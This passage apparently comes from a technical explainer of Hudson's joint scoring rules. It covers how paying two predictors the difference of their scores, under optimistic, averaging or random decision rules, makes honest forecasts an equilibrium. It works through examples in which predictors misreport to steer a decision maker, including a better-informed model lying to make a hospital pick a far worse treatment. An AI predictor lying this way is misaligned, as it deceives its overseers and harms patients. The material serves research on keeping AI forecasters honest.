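Hudson gives a further rule that makes honesty strictly better for every action. The decision maker takes an action for which the predictors' forecasts differ, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. In the example, a predictor that corrects its forecast for B to 0.25 creates the only disagreement, so the decision maker takes B and the predictor expects to earn 0.092 under the logarithmic score.

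With two predictors, this leaves only one equilibrium. If they share a false forecast for some action, either can correct it and gain what the other loses. If they disagree about an action, at least one of them is wrong. The other can then report the truth about that action and copy the mistaken predictor's forecasts for all the others. They then disagree only about that action, so the decision maker takes it. Both must therefore be honest about every action, so they agree on everything and the decision maker takes the best action.

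If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no score can strictly reward a single forecaster for honesty about the untaken actions. Othman and Sandholm showed this, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalises their result. The reason is that a proper score can depend on the forecasts for untaken actions only through the action they lead the decision maker to take. A second predictor gives the decision maker something to compare those forecasts with.

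A tiny disagreement between the predictors can make this rule select a bad action. Suppose two models advise the hospital where extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%. Both forecast a 20% risk with extra care, but without it one reports 90% and the other 89.9%. Under the rule, the hospital would withhold extra care, because that is where the forecasts differ. If the models differ slightly about everything, as two separately trained models almost certainly would, the choice has nothing to do with what the hospital wants. The hospital could ignore disagreements below some threshold, but then lies smaller than the threshold would go unpunished.

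Small errors do much less harm under the optimistic and averaging rules. If every reported chance of success is within 0.02 of the truth, the action that looks best under either rule has a true chance of success at most 0.04 below the best action's.

### Whether the decision maker can keep to the rule

All of these theorems assume that the predictors know the decision rule and expect the decision maker to follow it even when the reports conflict. In equilibrium under the optimistic rule, both predictors report the truth about the best action, so the decision maker never has to settle a conflict about it. But they do so because of what they expect to happen if they don't. Hudson acknowledges that the optimistic and random rules can be hard to commit to, because a decision maker with conflicting forecasts may not want to discard half of them.

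Suppose both predictors put a patient's risk of death at 30% under ordinary care. For a new treatment, one reports 20% and the other 95%. The optimistic rule goes by the 20% report, so it requires the hospital to use the treatment. If the predictors know the same things, at least one of them is lying, but the hospital can't tell which. If they disagree because of honest error, the more favourable report will tend to be too favourable. Many doctors would refuse to go ahead. If the predictors expect this refusal, the hospital is in effect using the pessimistic rule, and either predictor can veto any treatment.

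The hospital still has a reason to prefer the more optimistic forecast. If it believes a false warning about a treatment, it doesn't use the treatment and never learns that the warning was false. If it believes a false promise, it uses the treatment, and the outcome lowers the score of the predictor who made the promise. Over a long series of routine decisions, that might persuade a hospital to stick to the rule. It is much less persuasive when an action could do irreversible harm, because the predictor is penalized for its lie only after the harm is done.

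Hudson introduces averaging because it uses every report, which makes it easier for the decision maker to commit to. But the decision maker still has to count reports that seem absurd. In the example with true chances of 0.6 and 0.55, the second predictor got the decision maker to take the better action by reporting that B was certain to fail. A decision maker who found that forecast absurd and ignored the second predictor would have only the first predictor's reports, and would take B.

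Commitment is less of a problem when a program makes the decision. The decision maker in Hudson's experiments is a program. Replacing its optimistic rule with averaging made no major difference to the results. A hospital could automate its choice of treatment, but its doctors would have to give up the power to overrule a forecast they didn't believe.

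## The theorem and its proof

Hudson's central theorem pairs the score difference with the optimistic rule. For two predictors, it rests on these assumptions:

- The decision maker picks one action from a finite set, and one of finitely many outcomes follows.
- Given any two distributions over outcomes, the decision maker prefers one or is indifferent, and its preferences are transitive. A fixed tie-breaking procedure settles every case of indifference, so exactly one action is best.
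- Both predictors know the true distribution of outcomes for every action, and each reports a distribution for every action.
- The decision maker chooses by the optimistic rule, going by the more favourable report for each action.
- The decision maker pays each predictor the score difference, based on a strictly proper score.

Under these assumptions, it is an equilibrium for both predictors to be honest about everything. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and both predictors report its true distribution.

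The first of these two claims is needed because the second would be trivially true if there were no equilibria. Hudson also proves that in every equilibrium, each predictor's forecasts rank the best action first. The decision maker would therefore make the same choice after reading only one report, but the predictors must expect it to read both.

A best action exists because there are finitely many actions and the decision maker's preferences are transitive. If there were infinitely many actions and the nth succeeded with probability 1 − 1/n, every action would be worse than the next. Without transitivity, the decision maker could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no action would be best.

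The theorem requires little else of the preferences. They don't have to satisfy the Independence axiom, which Hudson needs for averaging. For example, a hospital could rank every treatment with more than a 1% chance of paralysis below every other treatment. This cut-off violates the axiom because choosing at random between a risky treatment and a safe one can bring the overall risk below 1%, but the theorem still applies.

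Both steps of Hudson's proof use the fact that each predictor expects a payment of exactly zero in equilibrium. If a lie by one predictor lets the other expect more than zero, no equilibrium can contain that lie. The numbers below come from the earlier example, where A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, and the payments use the logarithmic score.

### No action can look better than the best action really is

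Suppose that in equilibrium a report made some action look better than the best action really is. In the example, that would be a report above 0.5 for A or B. The decision maker takes the action with the most favourable report, so it would act on a report above 0.5, which must be false because neither action's true chance is above 0.5.

The predictor who did not make this report can tell the truth about the same action. The decision maker still takes the action, because it relies on the more favourable report. The honest predictor then has a positive expected score, equal to the other's expected loss from misreporting, so the reports were not an equilibrium.

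For instance, suppose both predictors are honest about A, but the first reports 0.7 for B and the second reports 0.4. The decision maker takes B because of the 0.7. The first predictor's loss from misreporting is 0.430 and the second's is 0.050, so the second expects a payment of 0.380. If the second instead reports the true probability, 0.25, the decision maker still takes B and the second's expected payment rises to 0.430.

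The proof has the second predictor correct its forecast because that correction doesn't change the decision maker's choice. If the first predictor corrected its forecast instead, the most favourable report for B would fall to 0.4 and the decision maker would choose A. The first predictor would gain from its correction too, with its expected payment rising from −0.380 to zero, but for a different reason.

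This step also rules out exaggeration about the best action. If both predictors report 0.8 for A, the decision maker still takes the best action, but because of an exaggerated forecast. Either predictor could then report the true probability, 0.5, leave the decision maker to act on the other's 0.8, and expect a score of 0.223.

The correction works because, under the optimistic rule, a less favourable second report cannot make an action look worse. Under a strictly proper score, the false report lowers its author's expected score. Because both predictors have the same knowledge, the other can recognise the false report and correct it. The step does not exclude every false report about B, since a report between 0.25 and 0.5 overstates B without making it look better than A actually is.

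### Nobody can understate the best action

Now suppose an equilibrium contained a report that made the best action look worse than it is. The other predictor could report the truth about that action. By the first step, no report for any action looks better than this truth, so the decision maker takes the best action. The honest predictor again expects to earn what the other loses by misreporting, which is more than zero.

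Suppose the first predictor reports 0.3 for A, the second reports 0.1, and both report 0.4 for B. The decision maker takes B, and both predictors expect a score of zero because their forecasts for B are equally wrong. If the second predictor corrects its report for A to 0.5, the decision maker takes A, and the second predictor expects 0.087. The first predictor would expect 0.511 from making the same correction, because its rival's forecast for A is further from the truth.

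The order of the steps matters. If both predictors had reported 0.6 for B, an honest report of 0.5 for A would not have changed the choice, so neither predictor could have profited from it. The first step excludes this case because a predictor could profit by correcting the forecast for B.

Here the proof uses the other half of the optimistic rule, that one favourable report is enough to make an action look good. The pessimistic rule fails at this step.

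The two steps show that the only possible report for A is 0.5 and that no report for B can be above 0.5, so the decision maker takes A. The same proof works for any larger number of predictors. In that case, the predictor who makes the correction earns the average of the others' losses, which is positive even if only one of them is wrong. For example, if one of three predictors reports 0.3 for A and the other two report honestly on A, each honest predictor has an expected score of 0.044 when the decision maker takes A.

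### How much a correction pays

The proof needs only a gain above zero, but a predictor that optimises imperfectly might overlook a very small one. With two outcomes and the Brier score, suppose the predictors make identical reports that lead the decision maker to an action whose true chance of success is lower than the best action's by d. Then either predictor can gain at least d²/2 by correcting one forecast.

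The two true chances are d apart, and the worse action looks at least as good as the better one, so either the report for the worse action is at or above their midpoint or the report for the better action is below it. At least one forecast is therefore wrong by d/2 or more. The Brier loss is twice the squared error, so the loss from that forecast is at least 2(d/2)² = d²/2. In the first case, a predictor can correct the forecast for the worse action, and the decision maker will still take that action. In the second, it can correct the forecast for the better action, and the decision maker will then take that one. In both cases, the predictor gains what its rival loses.

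In the example, d is 0.25, so the gain is at least 0.031. If both predictors report 0.37 for A and 0.38 for B, each forecast is wrong by 0.13, and correcting either one yields a gain of 0.034.

The gain shrinks faster than the harm to the decision maker. If the two actions differed by only 0.01, the guaranteed gain would be 0.00005. If the predictors made identical reports and ignored any gain below 0.0001, the decision maker could end up with an action about 0.014 less likely to succeed than the best one. This loss is small, but much larger than the gain they ignored.

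### A shorter argument for two predictors

The theorem for two predictors also follows from a standard fact about zero-sum games. The argument is derived here rather than taken from Hudson's papers. In *Zero Sum Games*, Rubinstein (2005) says that a player maxminimizes if it picks the option with the highest worst-case payoff. He proves that in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium strategy does this, and that all equilibria give a player the same payoff.

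In equilibrium, both predictors expect a score of zero. The second predictor cannot expect more than zero by changing its report, or the original reports would not have been an equilibrium. Because the two scores sum to zero, the first predictor's equilibrium report must earn at least zero in expectation against every report the second might make, including a fully honest one.

Against a fully honest rival, a predictor's expected payment is minus its own loss on the action taken. This is at least zero only if the predictor is also honest about that action. Both reports for the action are then true, so the action looks exactly as good as it is. The best action looks at least as good as it is, because the honest rival reports that action's true distribution. The decision maker takes the action that looks best, so it must take the best action.

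In equilibrium, each predictor's report must therefore be correct about the best action and cannot make any other action look better than that one. The decision maker then takes the best action, and both forecasts for it are correct.

This gives a test that a report must pass to be part of any equilibrium, and you can apply it without knowing the actual rival's report. The table applies it to four reports, with the true chances again at 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

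| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken against an honest rival | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | A | −0.223 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | A | −0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | B | −0.253 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0 |

The first three reports cannot occur in any equilibrium. The last one passes the test despite its false forecast for B, but it would also have to earn at least zero against dishonest rivals.

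Rubinstein's result is about two players, because with three a player can lose without any particular opponent gaining. A slightly different form of the argument works for more than two predictors. Suppose one of them switches to full honesty. It expects to earn the average of the others' losses on the action taken, and in equilibrium this cannot exceed zero, so all the others must be honest about that action. By the same reasoning as before, that action must be the best one. Repeating the argument with a different predictor switching shows that the first predictor must also be honest about the action.

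### Predictors who choose their reports at random

Hudson defines an equilibrium as a set of fixed reports, but a predictor could also choose its report at random. Some zero-sum games have an equilibrium only if players can randomize. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

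The predictors' game always has an equilibrium in fixed reports, because both can be honest. The lecture notes *Two-person Zero-Sum Games* prove that such an equilibrium remains an equilibrium, with the same value, when the players may randomise. A lottery over reports pays an average of what the individual reports pay, so if no single report beats honesty, no lottery does either.

Letting the predictors randomise could still have added equilibria in which they sometimes lie. The two steps of the published proof do not rule this out, because in them a predictor corrects one forecast in reply to a known report. If the rival chooses its report at random, a correction that raises the predictor's score against one possible report might not raise it against another.

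The shorter argument is enough, at least with a bounded score such as the Brier score, which avoids infinite or undefined expectations. Each predictor can still guarantee itself zero by being honest, so in equilibrium both expect zero, and each predictor's lottery must earn at least zero against an honest rival. No report in the lottery can earn more than zero against that rival. If the lottery put any positive probability on lies that earn less than zero against that rival, its average would fall below zero.

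For example, a predictor who is honest 99% of the time and reports 0.2 for A the other 1% would lose 0.0018 on average against an honest rival under the Brier score. Even this small loss rules the lottery out of every equilibrium. So in equilibrium, with probability one, both predictors draw reports that are true for the best action and make no other action look better. The decision maker therefore takes the best action whichever reports they draw.

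### Ties

Hudson assumes that the decision maker's tie-breaking procedure covers even actions with identical distributions. Suppose a third action, C, also succeeds with probability 0.5, and ties go to whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Then A counts as the single best action, and the theorem applies to A. A and C give the decision maker the same chance of success, but the proof needs one action to be designated as the best.

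The same procedure handles a report of exactly 0.5 for B. If ties go to A, an honest report for A still leads to A being taken, as the second step requires. If ties go to B, a report of 0.5 makes B look better than A really is, so the first step excludes it.

With more than two outcomes, two different distributions can also be equally good. Suppose a hospital values a full recovery at 1, a partial recovery at 0.5 and death at 0, and cares only about the average. A treatment that always brings a partial recovery is as good as one that brings a full recovery half the time and death the other half. A predictor who reports the second distribution when the first is true does not change how good the treatment looks, so the published steps alone do not rule out this lie. Hudson's tie-breaking rules it out by ranking one distribution above the other.

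The shorter argument doesn't need a ranking of equally good distributions. The lie's squared errors for the three outcomes are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, so its Brier loss is 1.5. A predictor who told this lie about the treatment taken would lose 1.5 against an honest rival, whether or not the hospital cared about the difference.

The tie-breaking procedure must not depend on the reports in a way that defeats the optimistic rule. Suppose ties between A and B go to B when the predictors agree about B, and to A when they don't. If both report 0.5 for both actions, the decision maker takes B, which succeeds only a quarter of the time. If one predictor lowers its forecast for B, the two disagree, so the decision maker takes A and that predictor earns nothing. Raising its forecast for B only makes that forecast less accurate. Neither predictor can gain, so these reports are an equilibrium. Hudson's definition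 of the optimistic rule excludes this procedure, because it requires that lowering one of two equal reports for an action leave the choice unchanged.

### How the theorem changed between versions

Hudson and Treutlein's 2023 version allowed several actions to be equally good. The two later versions of *Joint Scoring Rules* assume a single best action and add the claim about each predictor's own ranking.

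| Version | Best actions | Number of predictors | What holds in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One or more | Two | The decision maker takes one of the best actions, and both forecasts for it are true |
| December 2024 | One, after tie-breaking | Two or more | The decision maker takes the best action, all forecasts for it are true, and every predictor ranks it first |
| 2025 | One, after tie-breaking | Two or more | The decision maker takes the best action, and every predictor ranks it first |

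The 2023 proof derives its contradictions slightly differently, by treating two cases separately. If only one predictor lies about the action taken, that predictor expects a negative payment and would do better by being honest about everything. If both lie about it, one of them can correct its forecast without changing the choice. The later versions cover both cases with one argument by first proving that every predictor expects a payment of zero in equilibrium.

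The 2025 theorem no longer states that forecasts for the best action are true, but Hudson still proves this along the way. The change follows from the new definition of "jointly quasi-strictly proper", whose honesty condition holds the action fixed. The score difference meets that condition under any decision rule, so the decision rule matters only for the requirement that the decision maker take the best action in every equilibrium.

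Both papers contain a slip in the formula for equilibrium. Hudson correctly defines equilibrium in words as each predictor choosing the report that maximizes its expected score, given what the others report. But the formula requires that no predictor have any report that would score at least as high as its current one. Keeping the current report always gives an equal score, so nothing could be an equilibrium under this formula.

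Replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than" fixes the formula, and the proof works with that definition. Excluding the predictor's current report from the comparison wouldn't fix it. Under that change, honesty would not be an equilibrium and the theorem's first claim would be false, because when both predictors are honest, either can change its forecast for B slightly without affecting the choice of A or its own payment.

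## Which reports can occur in equilibrium

The theorem guarantees that the forecast for the best action is true in equilibrium, but forecasts for untaken actions can still be false because the decision maker never scores them. In the terminology of *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, equilibrium forecasts are guaranteed to be observationally correct, meaning right about every action the decision maker might take after reading them, but not counterfactually correct, meaning right about the actions it won't take.

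Forecasts for untaken actions can still be false only up to a limit. If one predictor is badly wrong about an untaken action, its rival can exaggerate how good that action is, just enough to get the decision maker to take it. Both forecasts for the action are then false, but the rival's is closer to the truth, so the rival expects to gain. Hudson concludes that predictors have an incentive "not to lie too drastically". He describes the limit only in words, so the exact set of equilibria and the numbers below are worked out here from his description.

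### How false a forecast for an untaken action can be

To get the decision maker to take a worse action, a predictor facing an honest forecast for the best action has to make the worse one look better than the best action really is. Some reports that do this cost less accuracy than others. Call the one with the smallest loss from misreporting the cheapest lie for that action. With two predictors, a pair of reports is an equilibrium under the optimistic rule exactly when each predictor

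- reports the truth about the best action;
- makes no other action look better than the best one;
- has a loss on each other action no larger than the loss from the cheapest lie for it.

Such reports are an equilibrium because neither predictor can gain by changing its report. Suppose one does. If the decision maker still takes the best action, the rival is honest about that action, so the predictor scores at most zero. If the decision maker takes another action, the predictor must have exaggerated it, since the rival's report doesn't make it look good enough to be chosen. The exaggeration lowers the predictor's score by at least the minimum loss from any lie that would get that action chosen. The rival's loss is no larger than this minimum, so the predictor again gains nothing.

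The first two requirements follow from the theorem. If a report broke the third, the rival could tell the lie about that action with the smallest loss, the decision maker would take the action, and the rival would gain the difference between the two losses.

In the running example, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. We assume that ties go to A. The smallest lie that makes B look better than A is a report just above 0.5, which is 0.25 too high. Under the Brier score, a forecast that is 0.25 too low has the same expected penalty, so a predictor can report anything from 0 to 0.5 for B. The limit here excludes only reports that make B look better than A.

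The logarithmic score excludes slightly more reports. Getting B chosen by lying lowers a predictor's expected score by at least 0.131, and a report of 0.08 for B lowers it by about as much, so the report for B must be between about 0.08 and 0.5. Suppose both predictors report 0.05 for B. If one of them raises its report to 0.51, the decision maker takes B. The expected score for reporting 0.51 is 0.141 below that of an honest report, while the expected score for reporting 0.05 is 0.225 below, so the predictor that exaggerated expects to gain 0.084.

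The limits apply to each predictor separately. One could report 0.1 for B and the other 0.4, and neither would have a reason to move its report towards the other's or towards the truth.

With three or more predictors, the third requirement applies to the average loss of a predictor's rivals, so a single dishonest predictor can misreport by more. If two of three predictors are honest about B, the other can report as little as 0.042 under the logarithmic score.

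### Close alternatives and distant ones

The limit is much tighter when the two actions are almost equally good, because a small exaggeration is then enough to change the choice. If B's true chance is 0.49, the smallest exaggeration that changes the choice is only 0.01, and the report for B must lie between 0.48 and 0.5. The table keeps A's true chance at 0.5 and also shows the range under averaging.

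| True chance for B | Optimistic rule, Brier score | Optimistic rule, log score | Averaging, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.080 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.5 | 0.305 to 0.5 | 0.40 only |
| 0.49 | 0.48 to 0.5 | 0.480 to 0.5 | 0.49 only |

For the Brier score under the optimistic rule, the lowest report for B is twice B's true chance minus A's, or zero if that is negative. A decision maker who doesn't know the true chances can therefore infer that B's is at most the average of the two reports. If a predictor reports 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, then B has at most a 30% chance of success. There is no matching lower limit, because a report of 0.4 for B is possible in equilibrium even if B is certain to fail.

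This matters when a decision maker wants to know more than which action to take. In the hospital example, a patient has an 80% chance of surviving with extra care and a 10% chance without it. The predictors must report the 80% correctly, but under the Brier score they can report anything between 0 and 80% for ordinary care. The extra care may therefore appear to save anywhere from 80 in every 100 patients to almost none. The hospital can rely on the reports to choose extra care and to predict survival with it, but not to measure its benefit. The logarithmic score barely helps, because it only excludes reports below about 0.00004%.

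If the best action is certain to succeed, no other action can look better, so no lie can change the choice. The forecasts for the other actions can then be anything.

### Why averaging leaves less room

When the decision maker averages the predictors' reports, a predictor that wants B taken can falsely report that A is certain to fail instead of exaggerating B's chances. This is the same kind of unscored lie that a predictor used earlier to get the best action taken, but here it lets the predictor profit from a rival's error about B.

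Suppose both predictors report 0.5 for A, the first reports 0.35 for B, and B's true chance is 0.4. The second predictor can report 0 for A and the true 0.4 for B. The averages become 0.25 for A and 0.375 for B, so the decision maker takes B and the second predictor expects to gain 0.005 under the Brier score. This gain is small, but it rules out the first predictor's report in equilibrium. Whenever B's true chance is more than half of A's, the same reply works against most false forecasts for B, and slightly exaggerating B's chance works against the rest, so both predictors must be honest about B too.

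If B's true chance is 0.25, exactly half of A's, the reply works against any report above 0.25. Against a lower report, an honest report for B doesn't get B taken. If the rival reports 0.1 for B, for example, the other predictor has to report more than 0.4, which is farther from the truth than 0.1 and so gains nothing under the Brier score. The report for B can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.25.

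Under the logarithmic score, the only report possible in equilibrium is the true probability, 0.25. A predictor loses more by understating a chance below one half than by overstating it by the same amount, so the predictor who overstates it scores higher. For example, a rival who reports 0.2 loses 0.0074, while a predictor who reports 0.3 loses 0.0062.

### Rare outcomes that are worth a great deal

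In the cases so far, the logarithmic score limits lies at least as tightly as the Brier score, but with more than two outcomes the Brier score can limit them more tightly. Hudson expects the two scores to differ because only the logarithmic score gives an infinite loss for ruling out a possible outcome. He adds that the best score depends on the decision maker's preferences and beliefs about the true probabilities.

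Suppose the decision maker maximises expected value, counting failure as 0, success as 1, and a third outcome, a windfall, as 1,000. Neither A nor B can produce the windfall, so A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.25. A predictor can make B look better than A just by claiming that B has a little over a 0.025% chance of producing the windfall, whereas without the windfall it would have to double B's reported chance of success.

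Under the Brier score, a lie of this kind lowers the predictor's expected score by at least about 0.0000001. A predictor that correctly reports no chance of a windfall must therefore report B's chance of success to within about 0.0002. Without the windfall, it could have reported anything from 0 to 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, the smallest reduction is about 0.00025, and the predictor can report anything from roughly 0.24 to 0.26. Both limits are much tighter than before, but the Brier limit is now the tighter one. This is because a predictor that gives a small probability to something impossible has a logarithmic loss about equal to that probability, while its Brier loss is proportional to the square of the probability, which is far smaller.

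Hudson and Treutlein pointed out in 2023 that extremely good outcomes help keep predictors honest in this way. The threat of a predictor profiting from such an outcome is enough, since no predictor actually does so in equilibrium.

The help has a drawback if the predictors make honest mistakes, because a tiny error about the windfall can change the decision just as a tiny lie can. If one predictor mistakenly gives B a 0.03% chance of producing the windfall, B looks worth 0.55, and under the optimistic rule the decision maker takes it. The chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If success and failure were the only possible outcomes, an error of that size could hardly matter.

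In the December 2024 version of his paper, Hudson wrote that a little noise in the forecasts would at worst lead to a nearly optimal action. In the 2025 version, he makes this claim only for "reasonable preferences". The windfall example shows why some restriction is necessary. The hospital with the 1% cut-off for paralysis has a similar problem, because an error of 0.2 percentage points can lead it to choose a treatment it would otherwise have ranked near the bottom.

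### Which equilibrium to expect

All of these equilibria lead to the same action and pay both predictors zero on average, so neither the payments nor the decision maker's results give a reason to prefer one. Reporting honestly on every action is always one of them. Hudson and Treutlein suggested in 2023 that it may be the default, because predictors have no reason to lie about untaken actions and some reason not to lie too much. One of the two offered to bet that experiments would confirm this.

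A stronger argument for honesty under the optimistic rule is derived here and isn't in their papers. A predictor could report 0.5 for A and either 0.1 or the true 0.25 for B. Both reports for B are below 0.5, so neither can make the decision maker take B. It takes B only if the rival's report for B is high enough. The predictor's choice between the two reports therefore doesn't affect the action, whatever the rival does, and if the action is B, the honest report scores higher. If the rival mistakenly reports 0.6 for B, for instance, the predictor expects 0.245 under the Brier score with the honest report and 0.2 with the other.

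Honesty about B never does worse than any other report for B that is possible in equilibrium, and it does strictly better if the rival makes a large enough mistake, so a predictor who sees even a slight chance of such a mistake has a reason to be honest about B. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the same kind of uncertainty makes honesty strictly best. People report their beliefs at the same time, without knowing what the others will report, so none of them can be sure which decision will follow, even when the decision rule isn't random. Hudson's model lacks this uncertainty because each predictor correctly anticipates the other's report in equilibrium.

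The argument is weaker if accurate forecasts take effort. A consultant who is sure that nobody will choose B gains almost nothing by spending a week studying it. The consultant only has to know enough about B to keep the forecast within the limit, and almost any guess will do that for an alternative that is far from being chosen.

A trained model may not choose its forecasts for untaken actions at all. A commenter on Hudson's longer account of the work, *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, expects that in logical inductors, the idealised markets described earlier, forecasts for untaken choices would be left over from the period when it was still uncertain what would happen. These would probably be fairly reasonable, but nothing guarantees it. A trained model could similarly keep forecasts about B that it learned early in training, when the decision maker still sometimes took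 B, if it received no further feedback about B.

Hudson's experiments don't settle the bet, because they didn't test a decision maker that always takes the best-looking action. Models trained on the score difference did become more accurate when he gave all eight possible actions equal weight. But the simulated decision maker chose by softmax, a rule that gives every action some chance and better-looking actions a higher one, so the models received some feedback on every action. In one robustness check, Hudson gave a positive chance only to actions with above-median expected value and saw no major change in the results.

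### Randomising over acceptable actions

A decision maker who needs accurate forecasts for several actions can take the less preferred ones some of the time, instead of relying on the predictors to reach the honest equilibrium. Hudson's example of this need is an AI system that proposes many possible actions and learns from how good their outcomes are. Only one proposal can be carried out at a time, so the developers would have to train the system on predicted outcomes for the rest, and false forecasts would train it incorrectly.

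*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises earlier work on the single-forecaster case, where the decision maker would have to give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the payment by that chance. With two predictors and the score difference, the decision maker can leave out any action it would refuse to take if it knew the truth, so it doesn't have to commit to a lottery that might select a catastrophic action.

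The decision maker still judges each action by the more favourable report, but it now uses these judgements to assign a probability to each action. Hudson's theorem requires the rule for doing this to meet three conditions:

- If a predictor's forecast for an action becomes more favourable, that action doesn't lose its whole chance.
- If a predictor's forecast for an action becomes less favourable, no other action loses its whole chance.
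- If a predictor's forecast for an action changes but the action has no chance either before or after, the probabilities of all the other actions stay the same.

Under zero-sum scoring, both predictors report the truth in every equilibrium about every action that has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker also chooses each action with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth.

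Most of the proof repeats the argument for the case of believing one predictor at random. In equilibrium, a predictor can't gain by switching to full honesty, so its rival must already be honest about every action that would then have some chance of being chosen. The rival may still lie about actions with no chance of being chosen, but the conditions ensure that these lies don't affect the lottery. The predictors' roles are interchangeable, so both must be honest about the same actions.

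In one example, the decision maker can take a third action, C, besides the usual A and B, and C succeeds with probability 0.05. The decision maker takes the best-looking action 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it picks at random from the remaining actions whose reported chance of success is at least 0.2, or takes the best-looking action if there are none. This rule meets all three conditions. If the decision maker knew the truth, it would take A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time, and never C.

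Suppose both predictors report 0.1 for B, so B has no chance of being chosen. If one of them corrects its report to 0.25, the decision maker takes B 10% of the time. The correction earns 0.045 under the Brier score whenever that happens, or 0.0045 on average. If both instead report 0.3, B already has a 10% chance of being chosen, and correcting to 0.25 earns 0.0005 on average. Neither shared misreport is an equilibrium, so the only possible equilibrium report for B is 0.25. Without the lottery, it could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

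The forecasts for C can still be false, but they must be below 0.2. If the decision maker always took the best-looking action, these forecasts could be as high as 0.5. The decision maker learns that C is unacceptable without trying it.

The lottery lowers the overall chance of success from 0.5 to 0.475. The decision maker could reduce this loss by taking B less often, and the theorem would still hold, but the reward for being honest about B would shrink in proportion. If the decision maker took B once in a thousand times, correcting a report of 0.1 would increase the predictor's average reward by only 0.000045. A predictor that reasons perfectly would still make the correction, but a model that learns from experience would get few examples of B and might need a very large number of decisions to learn to make it.

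Unlike a single forecaster's score, the score difference doesn't need to be adjusted for these probabilities, because two honest predictors expect a difference of zero whichever action is taken and gain nothing by changing the probabilities. They don't need to know the exact probabilities, only which actions have some chance of being taken.

The third condition is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose the decision maker sees C as a backup for B. It never takes C, but it tries B only if C's reported chance is at least 0.1. If both predictors are honest about A and B but report 0.15 for C, the decision maker sometimes takes B, which it wouldn't do if it knew C's true chance. Neither predictor can gain by correcting the forecast for C, because the decision maker never scores it.

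The hospital could use such a lottery for two treatments with similar results, much as in a clinical trial. It couldn't use one to find out how many patients die without extra care, because it would have to withhold a treatment that raises survival from 10% to 80%. The predictors' forecasts for ordinary care could therefore still vary widely, and the hospital would need to estimate that death rate from another source, such as records from before extra care was available.

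## The assumption that both predictors know the same things

Hudson's theorem assumes that both predictors know the true distribution of outcomes for every action, but for the incentives to work, they only have to share the same beliefs. A predictor judges its reports by what it believes, so the proof still works if you replace the true distributions with the shared beliefs. The decision maker then takes the action that ranks first under those beliefs, and both predictors honestly report what they believe about it.

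The shared beliefs can still be wrong. Suppose both predictors believe that A succeeds with probability 0.2, when its true chance is 0.5, and both correctly put B at 0.25. Their honest reports lead the decision maker to choose B, and both predictors score zero because their forecasts are identical. When these same reports were a deliberate lie, either predictor could raise its expected score by correcting them. Here neither knows that they need correcting, so the decision maker gets the predictors' best opinion but no protection against a mistake they share.

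Each predictor must also know that the other agrees with it, because a small doubt about this is enough to make the forecast for the best action false. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, and both predictors know this, but each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other mistakenly believes they are 0.5 and 0.55. Under the optimistic rule and the logarithmic score, a predictor that reports honestly has an expected score of 0.002. If it reports 0.54 for A instead, it loses 0.007 when the rival knows the truth, since the decision maker goes by the rival's 0.6 and takes A. When the rival is mistaken, the decision maker takes B because of the rival's 0.55, and the predictor gains 0.453. Its expected score rises to 0.039. If both predictors lower their forecasts for A to 0.54, the decision maker still takes A, but expects a 54% chance of success instead of 60%.

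### When one predictor knows more

Now suppose the rival is mistaken. The true chances are still 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, but the rival reports 0.5 and 0.55. If the better-informed predictor is honest, the decision maker takes A under the optimistic rule, and the predictor's expected score is 0.020. If the predictor instead reports 0.4 for A and is honest about B, the decision maker rates A at 0.5 and B at 0.55, and so takes B. The predictor's expected score rises to 0.453, while the decision maker's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

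When both predictors know the same things, an honest rival's loss from misreporting is zero on every action, so a predictor gains nothing by changing the action. Here the rival's loss is 0.020 on A and 0.453 on B. Subtracting the rival's score still cancels differences in how predictable the actions are, but it doesn't cancel the rival's errors. A better-informed predictor therefore steers towards actions that its rival misjudges, whereas a lone predictor steers towards actions that are easy to predict.

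Other decision rules don't help. The table shows how the informed predictor fares against the same rival under three rules when the informed predictor always reports the true 0.1 for B.

| Decision rule | Expected payment for honesty | Reports for A that lead to B | Expected payment for the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.020 | Below 0.55 | 0.453 |
| Averaging | 0.020 | Below 0.15 | 0.453 |
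| Believing one predictor at random | 0.237 | Below 0.10 | 0.453 |

Both predictors want the decision maker to take B, even though whatever one gains the other loses, because each expects to outscore the other. The rival doesn't know that it is wrong. It believes that B succeeds with probability 0.55 and sees its opponent report 0.1, so it expects to earn 0.626 if the decision maker takes B and only 0.020 if the decision maker takes A.

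Hudson and Treutlein gave an example of this in 2023, with two models that predict how a user will rate a film. Both tailor their predictions to the user, but one always predicts with certainty that *Pulp Fiction* will get a zero. The other can then gain by getting the user to watch it. The weaker model would do better if the user watched something else, but Hudson and Treutlein point out that the gap in ability, or the decision rule, may stop the models' efforts to influence the user's choice from cancelling out.

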